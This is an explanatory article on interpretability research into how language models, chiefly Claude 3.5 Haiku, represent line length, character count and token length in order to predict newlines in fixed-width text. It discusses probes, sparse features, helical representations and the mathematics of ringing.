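# How text-only language models track line length, position and other visual layout

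## What a language model receives in place of a page

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and it writes by repeating that prediction one small piece at a time. People check the layout of much of this writing by eye, such as line widths in emails, indentation in code and column alignment in tables, but a text-only model has no view of the page. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens (usually words or parts of words) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so the network's only input is a list of integers.

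The integers don't record any measurements of the text. If the vocabulary lists "called" as 2,614 and "tin" as 9,870, those numbers don't show that the first word is twice as wide as the second. A newline is also an integer in the sequence, so a character directly below another on paper may come nine tokens later, or fifteen, depending on how the tokenizer split the words in between. Some tokens take up no room on the line. In a model traced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the acronym "NDAG" is represented by one such token, a Caps Lock marker, followed by tokens for the lower-case letters.

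Networks trained on text still handle layout. In 2015 and 2016, two groups inspected individual neurons of recurrent networks (an older design for processing text) by hand and came across some that tracked line length, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. The most detailed account for a modern model concerns line breaking.

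### The line-breaking task

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) analyses this skill in one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In fixed-width text, a writer or a program starts a new line whenever the next word would run past a set limit. Such text is common in training data, and the paper lists source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and judicial rulings as examples. Training penalises a model for missing a newline just as it does for missing a word.

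Three quantities define the task. The *character count* is the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the current token. The *line width* is the document's maximum line length. The *characters remaining* are the line width minus the character count. If the next word and the space before it don't fit in the characters remaining, the model should predict a newline.

A person could get the character count by adding up word lengths. The line width is harder to get because no token contains it. Each newline only gives bounds, because the last word on the line fit and the first word of the next line would not have. As an example, Gurnee and colleagues wrap the opening of the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters. The first line is 34 characters long, and a reader who has only the text can infer from it that the width is somewhere from 34 to 41. The second line is 40 characters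 long, which narrows the width to 40 or 41. The paper leaves open how closely Claude 3.5 Haiku approaches this ideal inference.

To study the skill, the researchers stripped every newline from a body of varied prose, then put newlines back at the last word boundary that kept each line within *k* characters. They used 28 values of *k*, from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. Because they had set the width, they knew all three quantities at every token. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

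Their running example is a short prompt wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" and stops there. The numbers are these:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Line width | 50 |
| Character count after "called" | 42 |
| Characters remaining | 8 |
| Needed for the next word, "aluminum." | 10 (a space, eight letters, a full stop) |

The next word needs ten characters and only eight are left, so a newline should come next, and the model gives it a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which takes the line to only 46 characters, so the word follows without a newline. Because the line break depends on which element has that atomic number, the model can't place it by counting alone. It must also have a candidate for the next word, and some information about that word's length, before it has written any of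 it.

(The prompt is also slightly less clear-cut than the table suggests. Its two earlier lines run to 49 and 47 characters, and the words that follow them are "the" and "element", so any width from 49 to 52 is consistent with the text. At 52, "aluminum." would just fit.)

### The parts of a transformer

These models are all transformers, the standard design for language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced much of the vocabulary that researchers now use for transformers' internals. The model first turns each token integer into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. It then keeps one vector at each token position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its result to them, and the running sum is called the *residual stream*. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands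 in large ones, so different layers can store different information in it.

Layers come in two kinds. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, so it can transform the information already there but cannot bring in any from elsewhere in the text. An attention layer contains many *attention heads* that run in parallel, and each head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Line breaking depends on this copying because the vector at "called" starts out with information about that token alone. Unless attention heads bring in information about the preceding words, the model has nothing to count.

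A head's work splits into two halves. If $x_i$ is the vector at the current position and $x_j$ the vector at an earlier one, the head computes a score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices of learned weights. A function called softmax turns the scores for all the available positions into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. This half, which sets where the head attends, is the *QK circuit*. The head then adds

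$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$$

to the residual stream at the current position. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ form the *OV circuit*, which sets what the head writes from the places it attends to. The two halves are separable: a head could attend from "called" back to the previous newline because of its QK circuit, and its OV circuit could copy from there how long the previous line was.

### How researchers read and change the internal vectors

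The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from the model's internal vectors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 accounts for 98.5 percent of the variance in character count. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) shows how many directions a set of vectors varies along. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with six directions capturing 95 percent of the variation among them.

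A probe can detect only a quantity that researchers have chosen in advance. The same researchers began with probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current token's position and the line width. They got further with *sparse features*. To find these, researchers train a second, simpler network (a sparse autoencoder or, here, a crosscoder) to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, without specifying which quantities the directions should represent. Each direction is a feature, active on few inputs, and many features have a meaning that people can describe. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten million features. One of those active on "called" in the aluminum prompt responds when the character count is between about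 35 and 55.

An *attribution graph* connects such features in a diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how strongly each node raises or lowers another. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the position in the current line and the width of the previous line both feed into features for the distance to the limit. The distance features combine with features for the planned next word to produce the newline.

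Ameisen and colleagues describe two weaknesses of such graphs. First, the graphs describe a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for the MLP layers, and the best replacement for their 18-layer test model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only half of the test prompts. Correcting the replacement for each prompt makes the outputs match exactly, but does not guarantee that the mechanism matches. Second, the graphs take the attention weights as given, so they show what a head carries but not why it attends where it does. This is a serious omission for a task that depends on comparing positions, so the line-breaking study had to analyse QK circuits separately.

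### Why a successful probe is not enough

A regression probe can accurately predict the character count from the model's activations, but this alone does not show that the model is counting characters.

A network computes its vectors from the text, and the text determines the character count, so a probe may be able to recover the count from those vectors even if they serve some other purpose. English tokens average about four characters, for instance, so if a model tracked only the number of *tokens* since the last newline, a probe could still estimate the number of characters fairly well. Later layers also might not use whatever the probe picks up. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that probes can score highly on properties a model does not need for its task.

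*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap on another subject. The researchers took a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true, and broke it down into sparse features. Some of these features mattered both to the probe and, by a separate measure, to the model's own answer. Deleting them flipped up to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting an equal number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. When the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds, the contrast shrank to roughly 10 percent against 6, so the features that mattered mainly to the probe had some effect on the answers but were still a poor guide to what drove them.

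A probe can be almost perfectly accurate without providing a way to control the model's behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with at least 99.9 percent accuracy at every layer of BAGEL, a model that handles images as well as text. Removing one relevant direction, and then sixteen, had no selective effect on the spatial task.

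To show use, researchers have to intervene. *Ablation* removes a component or a set of directions and records what the model can no longer do. It needs a control, since removing almost anything does some damage. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that carry the character count, compared this with removing an equal number of random directions, and found a large rise in error only where the next token was a newline. *Activation patching* replaces a vector, or part of it, with one from another input. At the end of the aluminum prompt they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for some other count *c*:

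$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Then they ran the rest of the model and checked its newline prediction. If later layers use this representation, a small *c* should make "aluminum" fit after all. The patch changed the model's decision, even when confined to six dimensions. This is much better evidence than the probe's results, though it comes from a single prompt.

### What "text-only" means for these models

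Every line-breaking experiment above used text as input, but that doesn't show whether the model had ever processed an image. A model trained on pictures of printed pages might have learned something about layout from them, which would make its skill less surprising.

Anthropic's documents do not settle whether Claude 3.5 Haiku is a text-only model. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* announced it in October 2024 as text-only at first, "with image input to follow". Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* also says that the model would launch as text-only, and adds that the company does not report its multimodal results, which does not mean that none exist. Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, a blog post with later updates, dates the arrival of image input to 25 February 2025. Google Cloud's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists images among the inputs for the original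 version, dated 22 October 2024.

If the version label means that the weights stayed the same, Claude 3.5 Haiku could process images from the start, which would have required training on images, and Anthropic had not yet enabled the feature. The label is not proof, since a provider could update a model without renaming it. A description of training data that omits images is also weak evidence that a model did not train on them. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) presents the preceding generation as multimodal, but its section on training data never mentions images. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably did train on images, so although it was text-only as a product at launch and in the experiments, it is not a reliable example of a model that learned layout from text alone.

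Open models give cleaner evidence. Pythia, a family of small research models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, is the best case because it learned from a text collection that anyone can inspect. Predicting newlines in fixed-width text is already a distinct skill in its smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is nearly as good. It learned from the text of web pages and cannot take in images, but OpenAI never released the data. Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 also take in and produce only text. Their developers keep the training data private, so the evidence for these three is the companies' descriptions and the models' lack of image input.

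## How a model knows how long each token is

To keep a character count, a model needs to know that "called" adds seven characters to the line (six letters and the space before them) and "tin" only four. The token integers don't show this, but a token has the same characters wherever it appears, so the model can learn its length once and store it. The obvious place to store it is the *embedding matrix*, the table from which the model takes each token's starting vector. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of practical tasks that depend on the characters inside tokens, lists knowing token length among the abilities a model needs for other layout tasks, including aligned tables, tree diagrams and maps drawn in text.

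### Length in the embedding matrix

Gurnee and colleagues grouped Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokens by length, from 1 to 14 characters, averaged the embedding vectors in each group, and ran PCA on the averages. The first two components arrange the lengths in a circle, the third rises and falls repeatedly as length increases, and the three capture 70 percent of the variance. The researchers also found sparse features that divide the lengths into overlapping ranges, roughly for short, medium and long words.

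Averaging hides how much the embeddings of tokens of the same length differ. The circle shows that embeddings vary with length in an orderly way, but not how accurately the model could determine the length of a single token.

Individual tokens had already had a direct test, in older models. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, trained a small neural network to predict a token's length from its embedding alone. They used 90 percent of the vocabulary for training and the other 10 percent for testing, and repeated this ten times with different splits. Four of their results were:

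| Embeddings | Mean squared error | Exact length after rounding (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.35 | 75 |
| BERT (uncased) | 1.52 | 43 |
| GloVe | 4.43 | 19 |
| Word2Vec | 9.48 | 27 |

An error of 0.35 means that predictions for LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 Meta model, were typically off by about 0.6 characters. Predictions for Word2Vec, an older method that learns word vectors without a transformer, were off by about three characters.

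There is an obvious worry about this test. Short words tend to be common function words and long ones rarer content words, as Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, so a probe might estimate length from frequency or meaning. The results for Word2Vec and GloVe make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their vectors also reflect how people use words, and the same kind of probe did badly on them. (The comparison is loose, because each model has its own vocabulary and training text.)

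### How spelling gets into an embedding

Most research on the characters inside tokens has studied their letters rather than their length. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a probe to spell out a token letter by letter from its embedding alone. After training on 32,000 tokens, the probe spelled exactly 31.8 percent of 1,000 unseen tokens correctly from RoBERTa-Large's embeddings and 32.9 percent from GPT2-Medium's. It spelled none correctly when given random vectors instead of embeddings.

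Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested only whether a probe could tell from a token's embedding if the token contains a given letter. Their headline score for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 93.7 out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing. Sato and Sasano argue that this figure holds only for the letter z. The original letter-by-letter results are consistent with that, since a, e, o and u score between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano's own figure for GPT-J is 88.0 percent, which falls to 84.0 when the tokens with and without the letter have the same lengths. The score falls because a ten-letter token is more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, so a probe that can detect length from the embedding can use it to predict letters.

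Larger models can spell almost perfectly when asked, although they never see characters. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) called this the "spelling miracle". It is less surprising given how inconsistently tokenizers split text. For GPT models, "dictionary" is a single token with a space in front, but without the space, at the start of a text, it becomes "d" and "ictionary". The plural, with a space in front, becomes "diction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". These variants appear in similar contexts, so a model benefits from treating them as related. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that learning the letters is the most general way to do this. They estimated that one sixth of a large training corpus contains over 200 tokenizations of a long word, counting its inflected forms and misspellings.

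They also tested the idea on a small scale by training simple word vectors on text in which they had split some words at random into other valid tokens. Splitting 5 percent of words raised the letter score from 63.2 to 66.0. Splitting 50 percent lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in the small corpus.

Sato and Sasano trained small language models from scratch on altered text. In one version they replaced every letter with a random one, which left no words or spelling rules to learn. A letter probe should then have scored 50 percent, but it scored 58.2. The extra information came from the tokenizer, which builds tokens by merging pairs of letters in a fixed order of priority. If "t" and "h" merge early, a token ending in "t" will rarely come just before one starting with "h" in the same word, because the tokenizer would usually have joined the two letters.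 A model that learns which tokens follow which therefore learns something about their letters. To check this, they wrote their own merge rules, and the probe scored 62.4. When they then swapped every token for a random one of the same length, the score dropped to 50.1.

English spelling also gives a model information about a token's letters. In another run, the tokenizer cut each word into three-letter chunks, whatever the letters were. The probe was at chance (50.1 percent) for chunks at the start of a word but reached 80.3 percent for later chunks, because English spelling limits which letters can follow which. Grammar helps too. About 12 percent of English words contain a "y", but 85 percent of adverbs do, so learning that a token is an adverb gives a model good evidence that it contains a "y".

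Training text also includes spelled-out words, such as "t h e", and alphabetical word lists. If models learned spelling mainly from these, a probe should detect letters best in frequent tokens and in first position. Kaushal and Mahowald found that rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier to probe, and that the probe detected first letters only a little more often than second letters (95.2 versus 94.5 percent).

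These experiments are all about letters. A model that knows every letter of a token also knows its length, so it could learn length through spelling, but wrapped text gives it a more direct reason to. Accurate token lengths help a model predict newlines, so training should encode length in the embeddings even if the model has learned nothing about spelling. Hyphenation also adds another way to split a word, so "dictionary" at the end of a line might become "diction-", a newline and "ary". Learning length through spelling and learning it through newline prediction are both plausible, but neither pair of researchers tested them. Training a model on text with no newlines and then probing its embeddings for length would show how much wrapped text matters.

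Models may not learn as much spelling as they could use. Itzhak and Levy trained embeddings to spell, then used them to initialize RoBERTa-Large. After 1,000 training steps, the model was no better than one initialized with random embeddings. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), however, reports that adding character-level structure to the embeddings improved models of several sizes, even on benchmarks that have little to do with spelling. Itzhak and Levy changed only the starting values, which training could overwrite, so the newer result suggests that ordinary training leaves some useful spelling information unlearned.

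### What later layers add

Later layers can compute information that a token's embedding lacks. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested four models of roughly seven billion parameters on single tokens of five or more letters. In three of the models, a probe on the embedding identified the first letter more than 80 percent of the time, but accuracy fell with each later letter. Yet one of those three, LLaMA3-8B, spelled 94.4 percent of the tokens correctly when given three examples.

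Hiraoka and Inui probed every layer at the position just before each letter was due, to find where the missing letters came from. Accuracy rose in the early layers, dipped, and then jumped. In LLaMA3-8B, the jump came about 45 percent of the way through the network. In three of the four models, it came at the layer that attended most strongly to the token being spelled. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the middle and later layers reconstruct the spelling. But the model is also about to write the letter at that position, so a probe on the late layers partly detects the upcoming output rather than a record of the token's spelling that other tasks could use.

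Claude 3.5 Haiku already has an accurate character count after layer 1, so the token lengths it uses for line breaking must come from the embeddings or the very first layers, not from a reconstruction halfway through the network.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a model stores about a word from what it works out when asked. They probed 16 open models at the word itself in a plain statement (*The word "cat" appears in this sentence*) and at the end of a question about the word. They compared each probe's score with a floor, the best score they could get from simple facts about the word, such as which letters it contains. At the word itself, the probes beat this floor for the first, last and most frequent letters in all 16 models, and about 70 percent of that advantage was already present in the embedding.

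For word length, by contrast, a linear probe at the word's last token beat the floor by only 0.3 percentage points. At the end of a question about length, with three worked examples in the prompt, it beat the floor by 38 points. The researchers conclude that models assemble a word's length when asked about it, rather than storing it with the word.

This result is compatible with the circle in Claude 3.5 Haiku's embeddings, because the two are about different things. A predictor that sees only which letters a word contains gets its length right 36 percent of the time, so a probe that merely matches this fairly high floor may still be reading something about length. The probe was also linear, whereas Hiraoka and Okazaki used a non-linear one and predicted the lengths of whole words from LLaMA2-7B with a squared error of 0.35. Most importantly, the test used words, not tokens. The prompts put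 each word immediately after a quotation mark, and the "dictionary" example shows how easily a tokenizer splits a word in that position. The length of a split word isn't in the embedding of any of its tokens, but a model that counts characters along a line doesn't need it there if it can add up the lengths of the pieces.

### Memorised vocabularies and other shortcuts

Internal vectors have so many dimensions that a probe with few training examples can memorise which vector goes with which answer. Acharya and colleagues ran into this while developing their method. With a pool of about 100 words, and the same words in the training and test data, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the most frequent letter with perfect accuracy. On words it had not seen, its accuracy was 36 percent, against 31 percent for always giving the most common answer. That low score was also misleading, because the probe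 trained on only about 26 words in each round. With a pool of 6,000 words and unseen test words, accuracy was 84.5 percent.

Probes must therefore be tested on unseen items, but these can still be too similar to the training data. A probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed each test token's nearest neighbours from the training set, along with any token that shared its dictionary form, the share of tokens spelled exactly right fell from 31.8 to 17.7 percent for RoBERTa-Large and from 32.9 to 16.5 percent for GPT2-Medium. Similar tokens in the training set may therefore account for roughly half of the original result. The rest is harder to dismiss, because the probe failed when given random vectors.

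Whether researchers hold out words or tokens for testing also matters. Acharya and colleagues held out words, so a test word could end in the same token as a training word, and the probe could have memorised that token's last letter. They acknowledge that this may inflate their result for last letters. The overlap may also help explain why their linear probes found letters in embeddings, while Hiraoka and Inui, who tested on unseen tokens, report that a linear probe could not extract any and that they needed a non-linear one.

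Even when no token appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can still use shortcuts such as token length. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split to train probes to count how often a given letter occurs in a token. Accuracy was above 90 percent in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, although the models they tested answered letter-counting questions little better than chance. They argue that the split rules out memorisation, so they ran no further controls. It does, but a probe could still estimate the count from length, because words with three of the same letter are usually long. In Acharya and colleagues' first letter-counting test, which had similar numbers of words for each count, length alone gave the right answer 44 percent of the time, against 31 percent for always giving the most common count. Probes beat the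 floor in only 2 of 16 models, but in 14 after the researchers rebuilt the word list to remove this and other shortcuts. Datta and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of words for each count, so their probes may sometimes have relied on length.

None of these probing studies changed the length information in the embeddings to see whether the model's character count changed too. So the best evidence that a model uses this information comes from the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues traced how the attention heads that build up the character count transform the embeddings of the tokens they attend to. They found that the heads adjust their estimate according to whether those tokens are longer or shorter than average.

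## How the position in a line is represented

Gurnee and colleagues found that the average vectors form a twisting curve in the vector space of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This doesn't fit a representation in which the vector moves the same distance in a single direction for each character, even though the linear probe's success suggests one. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1 (the second layer, since the numbering starts at 0).

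### Why a good linear fit does not mean a straight line

A linear probe measures how far a vector extends in one direction and is unaffected by anything at right angles to it. On a spiral staircase, the height of each step is proportional to its number, so a probe that read only height would predict the step number with a perfect $R^2$, even though the staircase curves.

A linear probe can have a high $R^2$ even if the curve doesn't rise steadily along any axis. For example, if 150 points are spaced evenly around half a circle, from the bottom to the top, the best linear prediction of each point's number from its coordinates uses only the height, which climbs slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. The $R^2$ of this prediction is 0.985, the same as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The match is a coincidence, since Haiku's curve is not a half circle and noise accounts for some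 of the probe's error, but the example shows how much a curve can bend and still give a high $R^2$.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, make the same point in general terms, that a linear projection can recover a quantity if its representation forms an arc. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a real example from simple word embeddings. The vectors for historical years rise and fall in waves along each principal component, yet a linear probe can recover the year by combining these waves, and its estimate becomes more precise as it includes higher-frequency waves.

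One way to choose between shapes is to fit several and compare the results. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a candidate shape, such as a line, a half circle, a full circle or a set of clusters, and looks for the linear projection of a model's vectors whose distances best match the distances on that shape. For dates and times, different shapes often scored about equally well, so the researchers ran statistical tests before choosing one. For twentieth-century events, a half circle fit one model best and a straight line came third. The paper did not study character counts, but a good fit there needs the same caution, whether the shape is a helix or a line.

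### Four descriptions of the count

Gurnee and colleagues describe the representation in four ways, each of which gives its own estimate of the count:

| Description | What it consists of | How to read the count from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | Ten directions, each active over a range of counts | Which features are active, and how strongly |
| Subspace | Six directions that hold 95 percent of the variance among the 150 average vectors | Where the vector falls within the six dimensions |
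| Curve | A twisting path through the subspace, with a point for each count | The nearest point on the path |
| Logistic probes | 150 classifiers, one for each count | The probability that the probes give to each count |

To find the features, the researchers averaged every feature's activity at each character count and kept those whose average changed smoothly and strongly with the count. Ten features in layers 1 and 2 qualified. At "called" in the aluminum prompt, the feature for about 35 to 55 characters and the one for about 45 to 65 are both active. Two features are also active at most other counts, and their relative activity locates the token more precisely than either could alone. Features for later positions in the line cover wider ranges.

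Gurnee and colleagues found features with very similar ranges in three dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that the number ten does not simply reflect dictionary size. They suspect that the start of the line serves as an anchor from which the other ranges follow. Some features did split, though. Three respond between about 20 and 45 characters, but one does so at every line width, another responds more strongly in wide lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. The count features are therefore not completely independent of line width.

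Results for other quantities have been less tidy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. A small group of features can span the space around the whole curve and be active together everywhere on it, or each feature can cover its own stretch, which they call tiling. The sparse autoencoders they studied tended to mix the two, dividing some stretches too finely and covering others with several redundant features.

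Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten features look much more like clean tiling. This may be partly because the researchers searched for smooth profiles, which would pass over ragged fragments. But the ten features can't be missing much. When the researchers rebuilt each vector from them alone and averaged the results by count, they got almost the same curve as from the full vectors, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

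In the first three principal components the curve looks like a helix, and in the next three it has a more complicated twist. PCA can produce helices from any smoothly changing data, so these plots are weak evidence on their own. The curve consists of averages, and the vectors of individual tokens scatter around it. Gurnee and colleagues treat the point on the curve nearest to a token's vector as the model's estimate of position, and the vector's length within the subspace as the model's confidence.

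After layer 1, the logistic probes estimate the character count with a root mean squared error of 5 characters. The linear probe's $R^2$ of 0.985 would imply a similar error if counts from 1 to 150 were equally common. An estimate this rough would often be wrong in cases like the aluminum prompt, where the next word overruns the line by only two characters. Later layers make the estimate more precise.

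Each probe responds most strongly near its own count. The response falls away on either side, as expected, but then partly recovers further out. In a grid of probes against true counts, this appears as a bright diagonal with two faint bands on each side. The cosine similarities between the average vectors, and between the feature directions, show the same pattern. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern *ringing*, after the ripples that follow a sharp peak in signal processing.

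### Why a curve works better than one dimension or 150

With only one dimension, the model would have to represent the character count by the vector's length. If each character adds $\delta$ to the vector, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. A large $\delta$ makes the vectors for high counts extremely long, while a small $\delta$ lets noise obscure the difference between neighbouring counts such as 41 and 42. Normalisation makes this worse because transformer layers rescale vectors to a standard size before using them, which discards length but mostly preserves direction. Moving a vector along a straight line can turn its direction by at most 180 degrees, so counts far along the line end up with nearly the same direction.

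Comparing two quantities would also be difficult. An attention head scores a pair of vectors by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, so with one coordinate each, the score is just a product. A count of 42 on a 50-character line would score 2,100, while a count of 50 on a 100-character line would score 5,000, although that line is only half full. No threshold on this score could detect the end of a line.

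Two dimensions are enough for an attention head to compare the character count $c$ with the line width $w$. If both are represented as unit vectors on a circle, with $\theta$ degrees per character, their dot product is $\cos(\theta(c-w))$, which depends only on the difference between them. If the head first rotates one of the vectors by a suitable fixed angle, the score peaks a few characters before the end of the line, whatever the width. With more dimensions, the curve formed by the count vectors can bend more, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

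At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own dimension. This would take up 150 dimensions of the residual stream, which also has to hold everything else the model computes about the text. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140, so even a slightly wrong estimate would have a completely different representation from the right one.

Modell and colleagues add that a curve is more useful to later layers than a straight line. If a quantity lies on a straight line, a linear read-out of it can only rise or only fall, so a layer that applies a threshold to the read-out can detect "more than 35 characters" but not "between 35 and 55". A curve through more dimensions lets linear read-outs follow more complicated functions of the quantity, including ones that peak in the middle, which all ten count features need.

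It is less clear how much the exact shape matters. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained small add-on modules for Llama-3.1-8B that pulled its average vector for each count towards an ideal shape, without any training on the model's output. The model's average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3 when the target was a helix, and to 8.4 when it was a line of evenly spaced points. This suggests that most of the benefit came from a cleaner count and only a little from the ideal helix. It does not show that a line would be sufficient, because training towards the line constrained only the direction that a linear count probe reads, and the model could keep its bends in every other direction.

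### Where the ringing comes from

Ringing makes the representations of some distant counts resemble each other. Gurnee and colleagues show that it results from fitting a sharp pattern of similarity into few dimensions.

Suppose there are $n$ counts, arranged in a ring so that there are no ends. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to its neighbours' and at right angles to all the others. The desired similarity between counts $i$ and $j$ then depends only on how far apart they are, so $X_{ij} = f(i-j)$, where $f$ has a narrow peak at zero. Each row of the matrix $X$ is the row above shifted by one place, which makes $X$ a *circulant* matrix. The columns of its square root are vectors with exactly these similarities, but they generally need about as many dimensions as there are counts.

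The discrete Fourier transform diagonalises every circulant matrix, so $X$ is a sum of waves:

$$X_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\lambda_m \cos\frac{2\pi m(i-j)}{n}, \qquad \lambda_m = \sum_{d=0}^{n-1} f(d)\cos\frac{2\pi m d}{n}$$

The numbers $\lambda_m$ are both the eigenvalues of $X$ and the Fourier coefficients of $f$. The $k$-dimensional approximation with the smallest squared error keeps only the $k$ largest $\lambda_m$.

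A ring of twelve counts is enough to show the effect. Let the wanted similarity be 1 for a count with itself, 0.5 for its immediate neighbours and 0 for all others. Then $\lambda_m = 1 + \cos(30^\circ m)$. The largest eigenvalue is 2, followed by two of 1.87, two of 1.5, and smaller ones down to 0. An exact solution needs eleven dimensions. With only the top five, the similarity of two counts $d$ steps apart becomes

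$$\frac{1}{12}\left(2 + 3.73\cos 30^\circ d + 3\cos 60^\circ d\right)$$

Dividing by the value at $d=0$ turns this into a cosine similarity:

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The central peak is wider, and beyond it the similarity goes negative and then positive again. In the full sum, the fast waves cancel the slow ones at every distance greater than one step. Removing the fast waves leaves the slow ones uncancelled, which produces the side bands.

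A sharper peak makes the bands stronger. If the target similarity between neighbours is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same five dimensions give −0.17 at four steps and 0.17 at six. Gurnee and colleagues see this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the peaks get narrower from layer 0 to layer 3 as the model refines its estimate, and the outer bands get higher.

Of the five dimensions, one is constant, two trace a circle once over the twelve counts, and the other two trace a circle twice. Together they make a rippled loop. A single linear map moves every point one step along the loop by rotating the first pair by 30 degrees and the second by 60. An attention head needs a map like this to line up each count with a slightly larger line width.

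A line of text has two ends, unlike a ring. Karkada and colleagues work out this open-ended case for word embeddings, as part of a theory of how text statistics shape geometry, and also find sines and cosines. For Haiku's curve, Gurnee and colleagues compared Fourier waves with principal components, which capture the most variance possible for a given number of directions. The waves captured at most 10 percent less variance. Some shortfall was to be expected, because regular waves can't reproduce the way the ranges widen along the line.

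The same researchers also produced ripples without choosing any waves in advance. They simulated 100 points, again arranged in a ring, on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side, a number chosen to match the probes' error, and repelled all the others. (As printed, the formula for the attraction turns into repulsion from the fourth neighbour on, so it may contain a mistake.) The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities showed side bands. A narrower zone of attraction or more dimensions made the curve bend more. In three dimensions it resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape that Modell and colleagues had found in model vectors for colours, dates and years.

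The simulation explains the ripples in Haiku's curve but not the rotation, a linear map that slides the curve along itself. Curves that bend a lot usually have no such map, though the Fourier curve and Haiku's both do. Crowding alone therefore doesn't account for the shape of Haiku's curve. The need to compare character counts with line widths may also have contributed.

### What similarity reveals about distance

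Because of ringing, cosine similarity is a poor guide to how far apart two counts are, except at short range. In the twelve-count example, counts six steps apart are more alike than counts three steps apart. The theory of Modell and colleagues needs only the short range. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance $d$ between them, and assume that for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, the cosine similarity of their vectors is some function $g(d(z,z')^2)$ that decreases at zero. They then prove that

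$$\text{length along the curve} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{length in the original quantity}$$

Adding up many short steps, each measured by cosine similarity, therefore gives the true distance, apart from a constant factor. In the five-dimensional example the factor is 0.70 per step, so the loop has a length of 8.4. A plain circle on the same sphere could be no longer than 6.3, so the ripples allow more distance between neighbours.

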